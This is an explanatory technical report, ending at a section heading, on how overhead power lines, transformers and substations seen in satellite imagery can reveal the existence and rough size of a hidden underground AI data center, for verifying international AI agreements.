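# Power Lines and Substations as Evidence of Underground AI Data Centers

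## How electricity reaches a buried computing hall

An underground data center is a computing facility inside a mountain, a disused mine or a purpose-built cavern. People, equipment and cables enter it through a portal, the mouth of a tunnel. Rock can hide the computing halls and much of the cooling plant from satellites, but a facility large enough to train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems needs as much electricity as all the homes in a city. That power usually arrives on a high-voltage overhead line and passes through a substation, a site where operators switch power between lines and transformers change its voltage. The line and the substation are both large and mostly in the open.

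This equipment matters to people who design international agreements on AI because a state that had accepted limits on AI training could keep an undeclared hall. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists power grid analysis among the ways to find one, along with satellite imagery and the sensing of underground construction. It estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI training chip at the time, draw about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts (kW) per chip.

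Nvidia's data sheet rates its eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kW. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that working servers draw about 80% of that rating, or 1 kW per chip, and that cooling adds 30% to 110%. For small sites with ordinary air conditioning, Parshall settles on a total of 1.6 kW per chip. Large operators cool more efficiently. In its *Methodology* for sizing data centers, the research institute Epoch AI assumes that a whole facility needs 1.2 to 1.4 times the power of its computing equipment at peak. For a large hall, 1.3 kW per H100 is therefore reasonable, including cooling.

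A hypothetical hall draws 120 MW and lies 20 km from the nearest suitable point on the grid. It uses as much electricity as 100,000 average American households. At 1.3 kW per chip it holds roughly 92,000 H100s; at Parshall's 1.6 kW it would hold 75,000. It gets its power through a 220-kilovolt (kV) line with two circuits of three conductors each, and three large transformers at the end of the line reduce the voltage. The hall is modest by current standards, since Epoch AI estimates 147 MW for each building of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas.

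### Units and capacities

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives charge through a conductor, and engineers measure it in volts. Current is the rate at which the charge flows, in amperes (A). Power depends on both. Grids use three-phase alternating current, in which the voltages on three conductors rise and fall a third of a cycle apart, and for such a circuit

apparent power (MVA) = √3 × voltage (kV) × current (kA).

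Megavolt-amperes (MVA) measure the total load on a line or transformer, while megawatts (MW) measure only the power that does useful work. The two differ because some of the current only moves energy back and forth between the grid and the magnetic fields of the equipment. The ratio of MW to MVA is called the power factor. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) gives 5% as the typical gap between MW and MVA and adds that data center operators often allow for 10%. With a power factor of 0.95, the 120 MW hall needs 126 MVA, which at 220 kV means a current of about 330 A.

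High voltage keeps losses down because the heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current. At 33 kV the same hall would need about 2,200 A, nearly seven times as much, and the same conductor would waste 44 times as much power, which would be impractical over 20 km.

Installed capacity is the most that the lines or transformers could deliver with everything in service. Firm capacity is what remains after the largest single line or transformer fails. The 120 MW example has three transformers of 80 MVA each, so its installed transformer capacity is 240 MVA, or 228 MW, and its firm capacity is 160 MVA, or 152 MW. Installing a spare transformer is ordinary practice. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a 150 MW campus that could run on two 80 MVA transformers but would have a third as a spare. All three would share the load, since an idle transformer can deteriorate. In the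 120 MW example, each transformer carries 42 MVA on a normal day, about half its rating, and 63 MVA if one of the others fails. Likewise, either circuit of the line must be able to carry the full 126 MVA alone.

### From the grid to the racks

Electricity travels to the site from an existing substation or power station through lines on steel towers, along a strip that the owner keeps clear of trees. All of this is outdoors. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, campuses that need more than 100 MW are usually close to existing lines of 138, 230 or 345 kV, which keeps the new connection short. A builder who chooses a site for its rock has less freedom to stay near existing lines, which is why the connection in the example is 20 km long.

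At the far end, the line enters a switchyard. Circuit breakers there interrupt the current when a fault occurs, disconnectors isolate equipment for repair, and rigid conductors called busbars join the incoming circuits to the transformers. In an open-air switchyard, air insulates the live parts, so they need wide spacing and the yard covers a lot of ground. ABB's 2013 brochure *Why data center substations require specialized design* recommends at least two incoming supplies, because most data centers depend on one substation and cannot route power around it. Two circuits on the same towers only partly meet this recommendation, since one fallen tower can take out both. The brochure also favors switchgear sealed in insulating gas, which ABB sells. This switchgear takes less room and suits a substation inside a building. Epoch AI notes that Chinese substations are often housed in rectangular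 buildings, with the cables still visible where they emerge.

The power then passes through the main transformers. Each has copper coils around a steel core, and alternating current in one coil induces a voltage in another in proportion to the number of turns. To go from 220 kV to 33 kV, the first coil needs about 6.7 turns for each turn of the second. Units at data centers are typically rated at 50 to 100 MVA, and manufacturers build them to order, with waits of more than a year in 2024. They normally stand outdoors, where they can shed heat and where burning oil would do the least damage. Their location is also evidence of who uses the power. In Switzerland, for instance, Swissgrid's *Connecting a system to the transmission grid* requires a customer of the national grid to own its connection transformer and place it on land that it owns or has the right to build on. For a buried hall, the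 natural place is near the portal, because every further kilometer at 33 kV adds to the cost of cable and losses.

Medium-voltage switchgear, housed in metal cabinets with breakers and meters, divides the power from the transformers among several cables. On a surface campus, these cabinets may stand inside or outside the building. In the example, the cables then run through the portal. If each cable circuit carries 600 A, the hall needs four circuits, plus any spares. The cables fit along a tunnel wall, out of sight from above.

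A second set of transformers, far smaller than the first, reduces the voltage to a level that servers can use, which is 415 V in the United States. At surface data centers, these transformers commonly stand in rows beside the building, each paired with a diesel generator. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues show a Microsoft building with about 48 MW of computing equipment in five halls, and four transformers and four generators for each hall. The 120 MW example needs at least 43 such transformers if each is rated at 3 MVA. In a buried facility they go inside the cavern, because the total current at 415 V is about 176,000 A and they have to be close to the racks.

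The generators are harder to bury because diesel engines need air, an exhaust route and fuel. Data centers commonly store enough fuel for 24 to 48 hours. An operator can leave the generators outside, build ventilation for them, or accept less backup. Accepting less backup would not be unusual, since Epoch AI finds that a growing share of the largest AI data centers have backup capacity well below their peak power.

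Inside the hall, the supply splits between cooling equipment and computers. The computers' share passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries and electronics that typically covers the 5 to 10 minutes around a generator start, and then through distribution units to the racks. SemiAnalysis' *Inside the 800VDC Revolution* describes a shift in these last steps to direct current at about 800 V, fed through the hall into the rack. The shift affects equipment that was already indoors, and the hall still needs the same line and main transformers.

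### The supply that each size of facility needs

*The Anatomy of AI Power* puts a traditional data center at 10 to 50 MW and the first of the largest AI clusters at more than 1 gigawatt (GW). National Grid's *Distribution and transmission connections* reports British data centers of up to 600 MW. ESIG (2026) observes that single loads on North American grids now rival power stations in size and connect at every voltage level. A data center's size therefore narrows the choice of connection voltage but does not determine it exactly.

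A typical feeder, the medium-voltage line that leaves a local substation, peaks at about 6.5 MVA by Parshall's figures, so a 10 MW facility needs two ordinary feeders or a heavier dedicated one. IEEE's *Data Center Power* states that a 100 MW facility requires its own substation and a connection to the transmission network. *Connection to the main grid*, from the Finnish grid operator Fingrid, assigns loads of 250 MW or more to a 400 kV switchyard and smaller ones to 110 or 220 kV. *Principles and Guidelines for Connecting to the National Grids* (2025), from the Swedish operator Svenska kraftnät, requires at least 100 MW before the operator will build a new 220 kV station and at least 300 MW for a 400 kV one.

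| Power draw | Usual supply voltage | Usual equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 11–35 kV | Two or more feeders from an existing local substation; no large transformer on site |
| 100 MW | 110–230 kV | Two circuits and a dedicated substation with two or three transformers of 50–100 MVA |
| 1 GW | 345–400 kV or more | Several circuits and about twelve 100 MVA transformers, or fewer and larger ones |

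The 120 MW hall would qualify for a new 220 kV station in Sweden but not in Switzerland, where Swissgrid sets a minimum of 150 MVA at that voltage and leaves smaller loads to the local distributor. A government that wants a secret site can waive its own rules, but transmission losses still push it toward similar voltages over a distance like 20 km.

### Existence, size and purpose

Power equipment is one of several clues to an above-ground data center. Epoch AI recognizes AI data centers in satellite images by a combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation, and estimates their size mainly from the type and number of cooling units. Burying a hall removes most of that evidence. Nearly all of its 120 MW still leaves as heat, but a water pipe to a river or lake can carry the heat away without rows of fans.

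The loss also weakens a common claim about detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 MW. It bases this on cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building, and acknowledges relying on a single open analysis. It also says that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100) if operators actively conceal them. The example is near the top of that range. Its buildings and fans are out of sight, so the power line and substation are likely to be the largest objects left to examine.

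An analyst who finds them has three things to establish: whether a large load exists, how large it is, and whether it is computing.

The evidence is strongest for a large load, because lighting and ventilation for a storage tunnel would not need 20 km of 220 kV line and 240 MVA of transformers. But a state could attribute the load to a mine on the same supply, or avoid needing the line by putting a generator inside the mountain. Scher and Thiergart point out that naval reactors already produce from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts. They also consider a state that splits 100,000 chips among 20 sites. Each site would then draw about 6 MW, which the local medium-voltage network can often supply with nothing conspicuous above ground.

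Size is less certain, because the equipment sets only an upper limit on the draw, and the actual draw can be well below it. In the example, the transformers' installed capacity of 228 MW overstates the draw by 90%, and their firm capacity of 152 MW overstates it by 27%. The error grows if the owner has built for expansion or runs the computers lightly. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put average use at over 80% of computing capacity for AI training and at 50–60% for ordinary cloud services.

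Power equipment is weakest as evidence of computing. A metal smelter needs the same kind of line and transformers, and Parshall counts around fifty industrial sites in the United States with an average load of 150 MW or more, including refineries, steel mills and chip factories. Even a record of consumption over time may not identify a data center, because telephone exchanges and many continuous industrial processes also run at a nearly constant level day and night, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. Proof of computing would not prove that a site runs AI, because cryptocurrency mines also do computing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official American count of 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW and single sites of up to 500 MW.

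## What an overhead line shows about its capacity

The capacity of an overhead line depends on its voltage and on how much current its wires can carry. An analyst can often work out the voltage from images of the towers. The maximum current is harder to work out because it depends largely on the thickness of the wires, and no commercial satellite takes images sharp enough to measure that.

### Voltage, current and power

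The √3 in the formula for apparent power comes from adding up a circuit's three conductors. Engineers state a line's voltage V as the voltage between two of the conductors. Between one conductor and the neutral point of the system, the voltage is lower by a factor of √3. A conductor carrying current I therefore delivers V/√3 × I, and all three deliver 3 × V/√3 × I, or √3 × V × I. With the power factor included, the useful power in MW is

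P = √3 × V (kV) × I (kA) × power factor.

Suppose each conductor on the 220 kV line in the example can carry 900 A. One circuit then has a capacity of √3 × 220 × 0.9 = 343 MVA, or 326 MW at a power factor of 0.95. The two circuits can deliver 652 MW, and one can still deliver 326 MW if the other fails. The hall draws 120 MW. An analyst who mistook capacity for draw would overestimate the draw by a factor of 2.7 if they counted one circuit and 5.4 if they counted both.

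### Heat, sag and distance

Heat limits how much current a short line can carry. Current warms the conductor, the aluminum expands, and the wire hangs lower between the towers. Owners have to keep the wire a safe distance above the ground and trees, and prolonged heat also weakens the metal, so they set a maximum conductor temperature, often about 75°C.

IEEE (2023), the engineering society, publishes the usual method for turning that temperature into a current, as its standard 738. At a steady temperature, each meter of wire loses as much heat as it gains:

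I²R + heat from the sun = heat lost to the air + heat radiated away,

where R is the resistance of a meter of wire. Solving for I at the maximum temperature gives the rating.

Wind and air temperature strongly affect the result, but the standard does not recommend values for them, so two owners can give the same wire different ratings. *Analytical Description of Overhead Transmission Lines Loadability* (2019) cites an Italian standard that allows one type of line 2,038 A or 2,952 A (45% more), depending on the season and location. Owners also tolerate short overloads. *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data* (Britto, Spina and colleagues, 2026) puts emergency ratings at 10–15% above the continuous rating for 15 minutes to 4 hours.

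On a long line, voltage limits the load before heat does. A line stores energy in a magnetic field, which grows with the current, and in an electric field, which depends on the voltage. At one load, called the surge impedance loading, the effects of the two fields cancel and the voltage stays nearly level from end to end. This load equals V²/Z, where Z, the surge impedance, depends on the size and spacing of the conductors. The line data that Britto and colleagues use for 230 kV imply a Z of about 387 ohms, which gives a 220 kV circuit a surge impedance loading of 125 MW. Above that load, the voltage drops with distance along the line.

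Very long lines also have a stability limit. Power flows along an alternating-current line because the voltage wave at the receiving end lags behind the wave at the sending end. More power or more distance increases the lag, and if it grows too large, the two ends can no longer stay synchronized.

In 1953 the engineer H. P. St. Clair combined these limits in a single curve that plots the load a line can carry, as a multiple of its surge impedance loading, against its length. He drew it from practical experience, for voltages up to 330 kV. In *Analytical Development of Loadability Characteristics for EHV and UHV Transmission Lines* (1979), Gutman, Marchenko and Dunlop calculated the curve from a simplified model of the line and the grids at its two ends. Their curves for higher voltages were nearly identical to the original. They also found that the strength of those grids matters more as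 the voltage rises.

The 2019 paper analyzes a 400 kV line with three conductors per phase. Its thermal limit is 1,412 MVA, more than twice its surge impedance loading of 620 MW. With a power factor of 1, heat limits the load on lines up to 114 km long, the length at which the voltage drop reaches the permitted 5%. With a power factor of 0.97, the voltage drop reaches 5% at only 59 km. At 600 km the line can deliver 641 MW, less than half its thermal limit.

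The 20 km line in the example is easily short enough for its thermal rating to set its capacity. If one circuit carried the whole 120 MW, the voltage would drop by about 1% over the line, and at the full 326 MW by about 3%. For a hall 200 km from the grid, the thermal rating could be far higher than the power the line can deliver. But the builder could recover most of the lost capacity by installing a machine that supports the voltage at the far end. With such a machine, the 400 kV line in the paper delivers 1,393 MW over 200 km.

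### Reading voltage and circuits from images

The sharpest satellite images in wide commercial use have pixels about 0.3 m across. *GridTracer* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) maps power lines at this resolution because such images are available worldwide. The table estimates the resolution an analyst needs to measure each feature of a line, assuming the feature must span several pixels.

| Feature | Typical size | Pixel size needed | Use |
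|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared strip through forest | Tens of meters wide | 10 m | Route |
| Tower and its shadow | 20–120 m high, 8–15 m wide | 0.3–0.5 m | Height, rough voltage class |
| Crossarms and conductor positions | Several meters apart | 0.3 m, from an angle | Number of circuits |
| Insulator strings | 1–4 m long | 0.1–0.3 m | Design voltage |
| Conductors within a bundle | 0.3–0.5 m apart | 0.05–0.1 m | Conductors per phase |
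| Conductor thickness | 2–4 cm | A few millimeters | Current rating |

Insulators are the best guide to voltage. They are strings of glass or porcelain discs that hold the live conductor away from the tower's grounded steel, and a higher voltage needs a longer string. Fingrid's *Identifying the voltage level* gives about 1 m and 6–8 discs for 110 kV, 2 m and 10–12 discs for 220 kV, and 4 m and 18–21 discs for 400 kV. Someone with a clear photograph from the ground can count the discs, but the count can overstate the voltage because designers add discs where salt or industrial dirt settles on them.

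On most towers the insulator strings hang straight down, so they are nearly invisible from directly above. On dead-end towers the conductors pull the strings sideways, so they lie almost flat. These reinforced towers stand where a line ends or turns sharply, according to CPUC's *Transmission Structures*, a guide from California's utilities regulator. In an image with 0.3 m pixels, a flat 2 m string is about seven pixels long and a 1 m string about three, which may be enough to tell 220 kV from 110 kV in good light. An overhead line to a buried hall has to end near the portal unless the owner buries the last stretch, and the tower to examine is the one where the line ends.

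Tower height is weaker evidence. An analyst can calculate the height from the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun. With the sun 45° above the horizon, for example, a 45 m tower on level ground casts a 45 m shadow. But height also depends on the terrain and the distance between towers, so the CPUC's ranges overlap heavily. Lattice towers with two 220 kV circuits are 34–61 m high, those with two 500 kV circuits are 46–66 m, and those with one 500 kV circuit are 24–61 m. A 50 m tower could be any of the three.

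The arrangement of the conductors shows how many circuits a line has. Towers with one circuit usually carry its three conductors side by side, while towers with two circuits stack three conductors on each side. From directly above, the stacked conductors nearly overlap, so a line with two circuits can look like two wires and a line with one circuit like three. An angled image or a clear shadow prevents this confusion by showing the separate crossarms. The analyst also has to avoid counting the thin wires at the top of the tower, which protect the line from lightning and carry no load.

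Above about 200 kV, each phase may be a bundle of two or more conductors held apart by spacers. The gap between conductors is roughly one pixel wide in the best satellite images, so an analyst needs a photograph from a drone, a low-flying aircraft or the ground to count them.

The cleared strip is the easiest feature to find but the least informative about capacity. It is visible in free images with 10 m pixels, but only where the line crosses forest, and its width depends on local rules and on whether the owner has left room for another line. According to the European Space Agency (ESA), monitoring a line's construction over a large area usually requires very-high-resolution commercial images, even when the place and time are known.

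Tracing a line to the substation where it starts can also reveal its voltage, since it probably has the same voltage as one of the other lines there. Britto and colleagues automate this reasoning with OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit. When a segment has no recorded voltage, their program copies the voltage of the segments and substations it touches if at least two-thirds of them agree. In Virginia this worked for only 60 of 494 unlabeled segments, mostly because too few of their neighbors had labels. A person who traces a single line back to a major substation, as Cold War analysts did in the Urals, can use much more context than the program.

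### Conductor size, current and operating voltage

Even excellent images leave three things uncertain. The first is the conductor's cross-section. A common European type with 240 mm² of aluminum is about 22 mm thick and carries 645 A. Drake, the American type that Britto and colleagues assign to 230 kV lines, is 28 mm thick and carries roughly 900 A under typical American assumptions about the weather. Drake therefore carries about 40% more current, but the 6 mm difference in thickness is only a fiftieth of the width of a satellite pixel.

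Images also don't directly show how much current a line was carrying when they were taken. A wire carrying 50 A looks much like one carrying 900 A. A heavily loaded wire sags more, but so does any wire on a hot, still day.

Finally, a line may run below its design voltage. A utility that expects demand to grow can build towers and insulators for 400 kV and operate the line at 220 kV for years. The insulators then indicate 400 kV, but the line's actual capacity is 45% lower at the same current. If the line in the example ran at 110 kV, each circuit could deliver only 163 MW.

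### Typical capacities and the size of the errors

In *Modelling the high-voltage grid using open data for Europe and beyond*, Xiong, Fioriti and colleagues (2024) estimate the capacity of every mapped line in Europe at 200 kV or above. They take the voltage and number of circuits from OpenStreetMap, assume a standard conductor for each voltage, and apply the three-phase formula. Britto and colleagues use a similar table of assumptions for the United States. The ranges below combine the two sources. The lower ends at 110–132 kV and 220–230 kV are calculated for a single conductor carrying 900 A.

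| Voltage | Conductors per phase | Capacity of one circuit | At a power factor of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110–132 kV | 1 | 170–250 MVA | 160–240 MW |
| 220–230 kV | 1 or 2 | 340–600 MVA | 325–570 MW |
| 330–400 kV | 2 to 4 | 1,000–1,790 MVA | 950–1,700 MW |
| 500 kV | 3 or 4 | 2,000–2,230 MVA | 1,900–2,120 MW |

These are thermal capacities, so they apply to short lines. The top figure for 220–230 kV is generous. It comes from Britto and colleagues, who allow 600 MVA for a 230 kV circuit. That requires about 1,500 A, well above what the single Drake conductor in their table normally carries.

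A 110 kV line could supply the hall in the example, since one circuit with a 900 A conductor delivers 163 MW. Mistaking that line for a 220 kV one doubles the estimate to 326 MW. The error is larger if the analyst relies on typical figures for each voltage, because higher-voltage lines also tend to have heavier conductors. Britto and colleagues give 250 MVA for 115 kV and 600 MVA for 230 kV, which is 2.4 times as much.

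Misjudging the conductor can cause an equally large error. A 220 kV circuit with one 240 mm² conductor per phase has a capacity of 246 MVA. Assuming the conductor is Drake gives 343 MVA, which is 40% too high. Assuming a pair of 240 mm² conductors per phase, as Xiong and colleagues do for all 220 kV lines, gives 492 MVA, which is twice the true figure. Errors in voltage, conductor and number of circuits multiply. A 110 kV circuit with single 240 mm² conductors can carry 123 MVA. Mistaking it for a 220 kV circuit with pairs makes the estimate four times too high, and also counting two circuits where there is one makes it eight times too high.

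Sharp images can eliminate most of this uncertainty, because a good photograph of a tower shows the voltage, bundling and number of circuits. The thickness of the conductor and the owner's assumptions about the weather remain uncertain, and each can shift the capacity estimate by 40% or more.

Xiong and colleagues checked their assumptions against data that the German grid operator 50Hertz publishes on its own lines. The resistance and reactance they had calculated came close to the official values for 79% of the data they could match. These properties depend on the same conductor and circuit count as capacity does. Most of the mismatches arose because 50Hertz listed twice as many circuits, and some because a line had a stronger or weaker conductor than the standard type. Germany is a favorable case because its lines follow standard designs and volunteers have mapped them thoroughly. A state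 that wanted to mislead observers could choose unusual conductors.

### Finding lines automatically

A country may have hundreds of thousands of towers, so the obvious place to start looking for a line is OpenStreetMap. Hernandez Denyer, Lacombe and colleagues (2026), in *Why our society needs free and open power grid data*, estimate that it covers 76% of the world's transmission grid, or 85% excluding China. About 8% of the mapped lines lack a voltage and about 15% lack a count of conductors. Capacities and loads remain in the operators' own records.

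One way to search the map for a hidden facility is to look for lines with no known facility at one end, but incomplete maps contain many such lines. When Britto and colleagues joined the mapped segments in Virginia, they got 1,644 separate lines, of which 441 connected to a known substation or power station at one end but to no known facility at the other. They treat these as mapping artifacts and discard them. A line to an undeclared data hall could look the same, and an inspector would have to check hundreds of lines that lead to nothing hidden to find it.

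Software that detects towers in images could fill the gaps in the map. Huang and colleagues tested an early attempt, GridTracer, on 264 km² of images from Arizona, Kansas and New Zealand. It finds towers, marks pixels that look like wires, and works out which towers the wires connect. For finding towers, it scored 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.86 on a sample of the same images. For reconstructing the network, GridTracer scored 0.63 and people scored 0.77. Wires were a particular problem because pale ones are hard to see against pale ground. In a region absent from its training data, GridTracer's score for towers fell to 0.09.

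That last result matters most for verification, because a state with a secret hall will not supply training images of its grid. But the test included the small poles of local distribution networks, which are much harder to see than transmission towers. *PGRID* (2024) improved on GridTracer's average score for towers on the same images. It also mapped poles in Turkana, Kenya, from drone images with 6 cm pixels. Inspectors could obtain such images only with permission to fly.

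More recent work focuses on large towers and satellite images. *An Optimized Composite YOLO Model for Transmission Tower Detection* (2026) uses 1,575 image patches containing 2,577 towers, from Google Earth, Esri and the Chinese satellite Gaofen-7. Its detector achieves a mean average precision of 92%, a score that is lowered by both missed towers and false alarms. On larger scenes, its correct detection rate was 88% for Google Earth and 76% for Gaofen-7. The patches came from places chosen because they contained towers, so the 92% is a poor guide to how many false alarms a search of a whole country would produce.

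An analyst can still find a line when the software misses some of its towers. With towers every 350 m, a 20 km line has nearly 60. Even if the software misses a quarter, more than 40 remain, in a row that leads toward the portal. Misses clustered on one forested slope would leave a gap, but an analyst could trace the line across it by looking at the images.

Radar can extend the search to cloudy regions and allow it to continue at night. *Prompt Learning for Oriented Power Transmission Tower Detection in High-Resolution SAR Images* (2024) trains a detector on 1,614 radar images containing 2,066 towers, and gives it approximate tower positions from OpenStreetMap as hints. The method is therefore more useful for checking mapped lines than for finding undeclared ones, for which there are no positions to supply.

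None of these programs estimates capacity. *A novel dataset for transmission tower recognition in high-resolution remote sensing imagery* (Chi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, sorting towers into four categories. For now, software can narrow a search of a whole country to a list of candidate lines, but a person has to assess the insulators, crossarms and conductors on each.

### Why lines have spare capacity

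Owners rarely match a line's capacity to its first load. Making each of two circuits strong enough to carry the whole load alone doubles the capacity. At 220 kV, the air around a thin wire breaks down electrically, which wastes power and makes noise, so designers use conductors at least about 22 mm thick, or bundles of thinner ones. A single 22 mm conductor gives each circuit 246 MVA, nearly twice the 126 MVA that the hall needs. Even a 220 kV line with two circuits of this minimum size therefore has almost four times the capacity the hall needs.

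Cost also favors a larger line. A thicker conductor has less resistance, and the savings from lower losses are greatest for a load that runs day and night, as AI training does. Towers, foundations, land and access roads account for much of a line's cost, so extra capacity is cheap to add during construction and expensive to add later. An owner trying to conceal a site has another reason to build large at the start, because a second round of construction would give observers another chance to spot the site in satellite images.

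Capacity is therefore an upper limit on the power a line delivers, and that limit can change. Cold, windy weather raises it, and an owner can replace the conductors with heat-resistant ones that carry more current on the same towers. In the example, 45% more current on both circuits would raise the maximum from 652 MW to about 945 MW, which is still too little to supply a 1 GW campus without an on-site generator. The line itself could supply a 120 MW hall or a 300 MW hall, or carry no power, but the three transformers at its end set a lower limit of 228 MW.

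## What a substation shows about its capacity

The three oil-filled transformers near the portal set the 228 MW limit. All the hall's power from the 220 kV line passes through them, because nothing inside runs at that voltage. An analyst who can count the transformers and estimate their ratings can therefore learn more about the hall's size than from the line alone. Counting them is fairly easy in sharp satellite images. Estimating their ratings is harder, because transformers with the same rating differ in physical size, and many large units have two or three ratings that depend on fan cooling.

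### Equipment visible from above

The overhead line ends at a gantry, a steel frame that holds the conductors at the edge of the switchyard. Behind the gantry is a bay, a strip of ground roughly 15 m wide at 220 kV that holds the equipment for one circuit: a circuit breaker, disconnectors on both sides, and instruments that measure current and voltage. From above, the busbars look like long parallel pipes or wires running across all the bays. Each transformer also has a bay. The yard in the example needs two bays for the line and three for the transformers, and many owners would add a sixth to link two sets of busbars.

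Gantries and transformers are better to count than breakers, because the number of breakers per circuit depends on the substation's layout. One common layout uses three breakers for two circuits, while simpler ones use one breaker per circuit.

The main transformers are the bulkiest objects in the yard. Each is a steel box with banks of thin vertical radiators on one or more sides and tall insulated terminals, called bushings, on top. Concrete fire walls often stand between neighboring units, and their shadows help an analyst separate one unit from the next. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses the presence of transformers to tell a substation from a site that only switches power between lines. It recommends images with pixels of 0.5 m or smaller.

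Many yards also have equipment that corrects the power factor. The hall's 126 MVA combines 120 MW of useful power with 39 megavolt-amperes of reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing useful work (126² ≈ 120² + 39²). A capacitor bank, which looks like open racks of small metal cans, can supply reactive power on site so the line doesn't have to carry it. A large bank suggests a large load, but its size also depends on the grid operator's rules and on how much correction the servers' own power supplies provide.

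Shunt reactors do the opposite and absorb the reactive power that long cables and lightly loaded lines produce. An analyst can mistake a reactor for a transformer because both are oil-filled tanks with radiators, but a reactor has only high-voltage connections and no low-voltage side. Counting one as a fourth 80 MVA transformer would raise the estimate of installed capacity from 228 to 304 MW.

Software can do some of the counting. *Comparing Object Detection Models for Electrical Substation Component Mapping* (2025) uses a list of known coordinates to locate 11,085 American substations, then applies a detector to aerial photographs of them with pixels of about 0.6 m. It examines a square about 150 m across at each site, which would cut off part of a large yard. Software often misses or misclassifies equipment in coarser images, according to *A Reproducible Method for Mapping Electricity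 Transmission Infrastructure* (2024).

### Size, weight and rating

A transformer's rating grows faster than its size. The voltage that each turn of a coil can support is proportional to the cross-section of the steel core. The current that all the turns together can carry is proportional to the cross-section of the copper. If a designer multiplies every length by L, both cross-sections grow by L², so the rating grows by L⁴. The weight grows only by L³, and the area of ground the transformer covers by L². Therefore

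weight ∝ rating^(3/4) and footprint ∝ rating^(1/2).

By this rule, doubling the rating adds 68% to the weight and 41% to the footprint. Real designs depart from it because higher voltages need more insulation and some owners will pay more than others to reduce losses. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014) gives approximate figures for three-phase units, converted here to metric.

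| Voltages | Rating | Weight | Length × width × height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 / 13.8 kV | 75 MVA | 100 tonnes | 7.6 × 4.9 × 6.1 m |
| 230 / 115 kV | 300 MVA | 154 tonnes | 8.2 × 6.4 × 7.6 m |
| 345 / 13.8 kV | 300 MVA | 168 tonnes | 12.2 × 6.4 × 8.2 m |
| 345 / 138 kV | 500 MVA | 304 tonnes | 13.7 × 7.6 × 9.1 m |
| 765 / 138 kV | 750 MVA | 372 tonnes | 17.1 × 12.2 × 13.7 m |

The two units with a 13.8 kV side are the same general type. The larger has four times the rating of the smaller. Its footprint is about twice as large, as the rule predicts, but it weighs 68% more, far less than the rule implies. One of the two 300 MVA units covers nearly 50% more ground than the other.

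Even transformers from a single manufacturer vary in weight relative to their rating. The equipment dealer TDI Group has advertised three from the same factory. A water-cooled 90 MVA unit for an electric furnace weighs 117 tonnes with its oil, while a water-cooled 93 MVA furnace unit weighs 96 tonnes, nearly a fifth less. A 27.5 MVA unit weighs 56 tonnes, almost half as much as the 90 MVA one for less than a third of the rating.

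Estimating a transformer's rating from its footprint magnifies any measurement error, because the rating varies with the square of the footprint. In an image with 0.3 m pixels, the 75 MVA unit in the table is about 25 pixels long and 16 wide. Overestimating the length and width by one pixel each adds 10% to the area and 22% to the estimated rating. Radiators also make the estimate less certain. Sandhar (2024), in *Thermal Design Considerations*, a presentation from the manufacturer Prolec GE Waukesha, explains that customers influence where the radiators go and that engineers choose the number of radiators and the type of fan to meet a noise limit. A quiet transformer may therefore look bigger than a loud one of the same rating.

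Knowing a substation's voltage narrows the range of its possible capacity only a little. *Statistically Characterizing the Electrical Parameters of the Grid Transformers and Transmission Lines* (2017) reports a median rating of 83 MVA for 138 kV transformers in real grids, but the middle 80% run from 39 to 239 MVA. An analyst who identified the voltage correctly and assumed the median rating could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

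### One tank with several ratings

Heat limits a transformer's load, as it does a line's. The core and coils warm the oil, which rises, flows through the radiators and sinks back to the bottom of the tank as it cools. Engineers call this arrangement ONAN, for "oil natural, air natural". Adding fans to blow air over the radiators makes it ONAF ("air forced"), and adding pumps to circulate the oil as well makes it OFAF. If water carries the heat away instead of air, it is OFWF. TestGuy's *Transformer Cooling Systems and Methods Explained* notes that a unit with two sets of fans typically has three ratings, and that the fans may start automatically as the temperature rises.

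The transformer described in a data sheet from HGP Auction (2013) can carry 132 MVA without fans, 176 MVA with one set running and 220 MVA with both. At 220 MVA it turns 571 kW into heat. The core produces 140 kW of that at any load, and most of the other 431 kW arises in the coils and varies with the square of the current, so the total at 132 MVA is about 295 kW. The fans use only 20 kW, but they let the transformer shed nearly twice as much heat and carry 67% more load.

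Sandhar describes two sets of fans as the standard configuration. If the ratings of the 80 MVA units in the example have the same proportions as those of the auctioned unit, each can carry 48 MVA without fans and 64 MVA with one set. Each carries 42 MVA on a normal day, so the fans can stay off in moderate weather. If one unit fails, the other two carry 63 MVA each and need one set of fans.

The fans are small and often hang beside or beneath the radiators, where a satellite cannot see them. An analyst who identified the tank correctly but assumed it had no fans would rate it at 48 MVA. The three units would appear to have an installed capacity of 137 MW and a firm capacity of 91 MW. That firm capacity is lower than the hall's actual draw of 120 MW, so it would fail as an upper limit. A cautious analyst therefore assumes that every large transformer has all the fans its radiators can use.

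The top rating is not a hard limit either. Running a transformer above it heats the paper insulation around the coils, which then ages faster. Sandhar gives the usual formula for the speed of aging, relative to aging at 110°C:

exp(15,000/383 − 15,000/(T + 273)),

where T is the temperature of the hottest point in the coils, in °C. At 120°C the insulation ages 2.7 times as fast, and at 140°C about 17 times as fast. Insulation that would have lasted 17 years then lasts about one. Sandhar lists 140°C as the limit for long overloads and twice the rated load as the maximum under any conditions. Few commercial owners would accept such wear, but a government in a hurry to finish a training run might. Cold mountain air also helps, since the ratings assume air that averages 30°C over a day.

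### Why transformers limit the estimate more than the line

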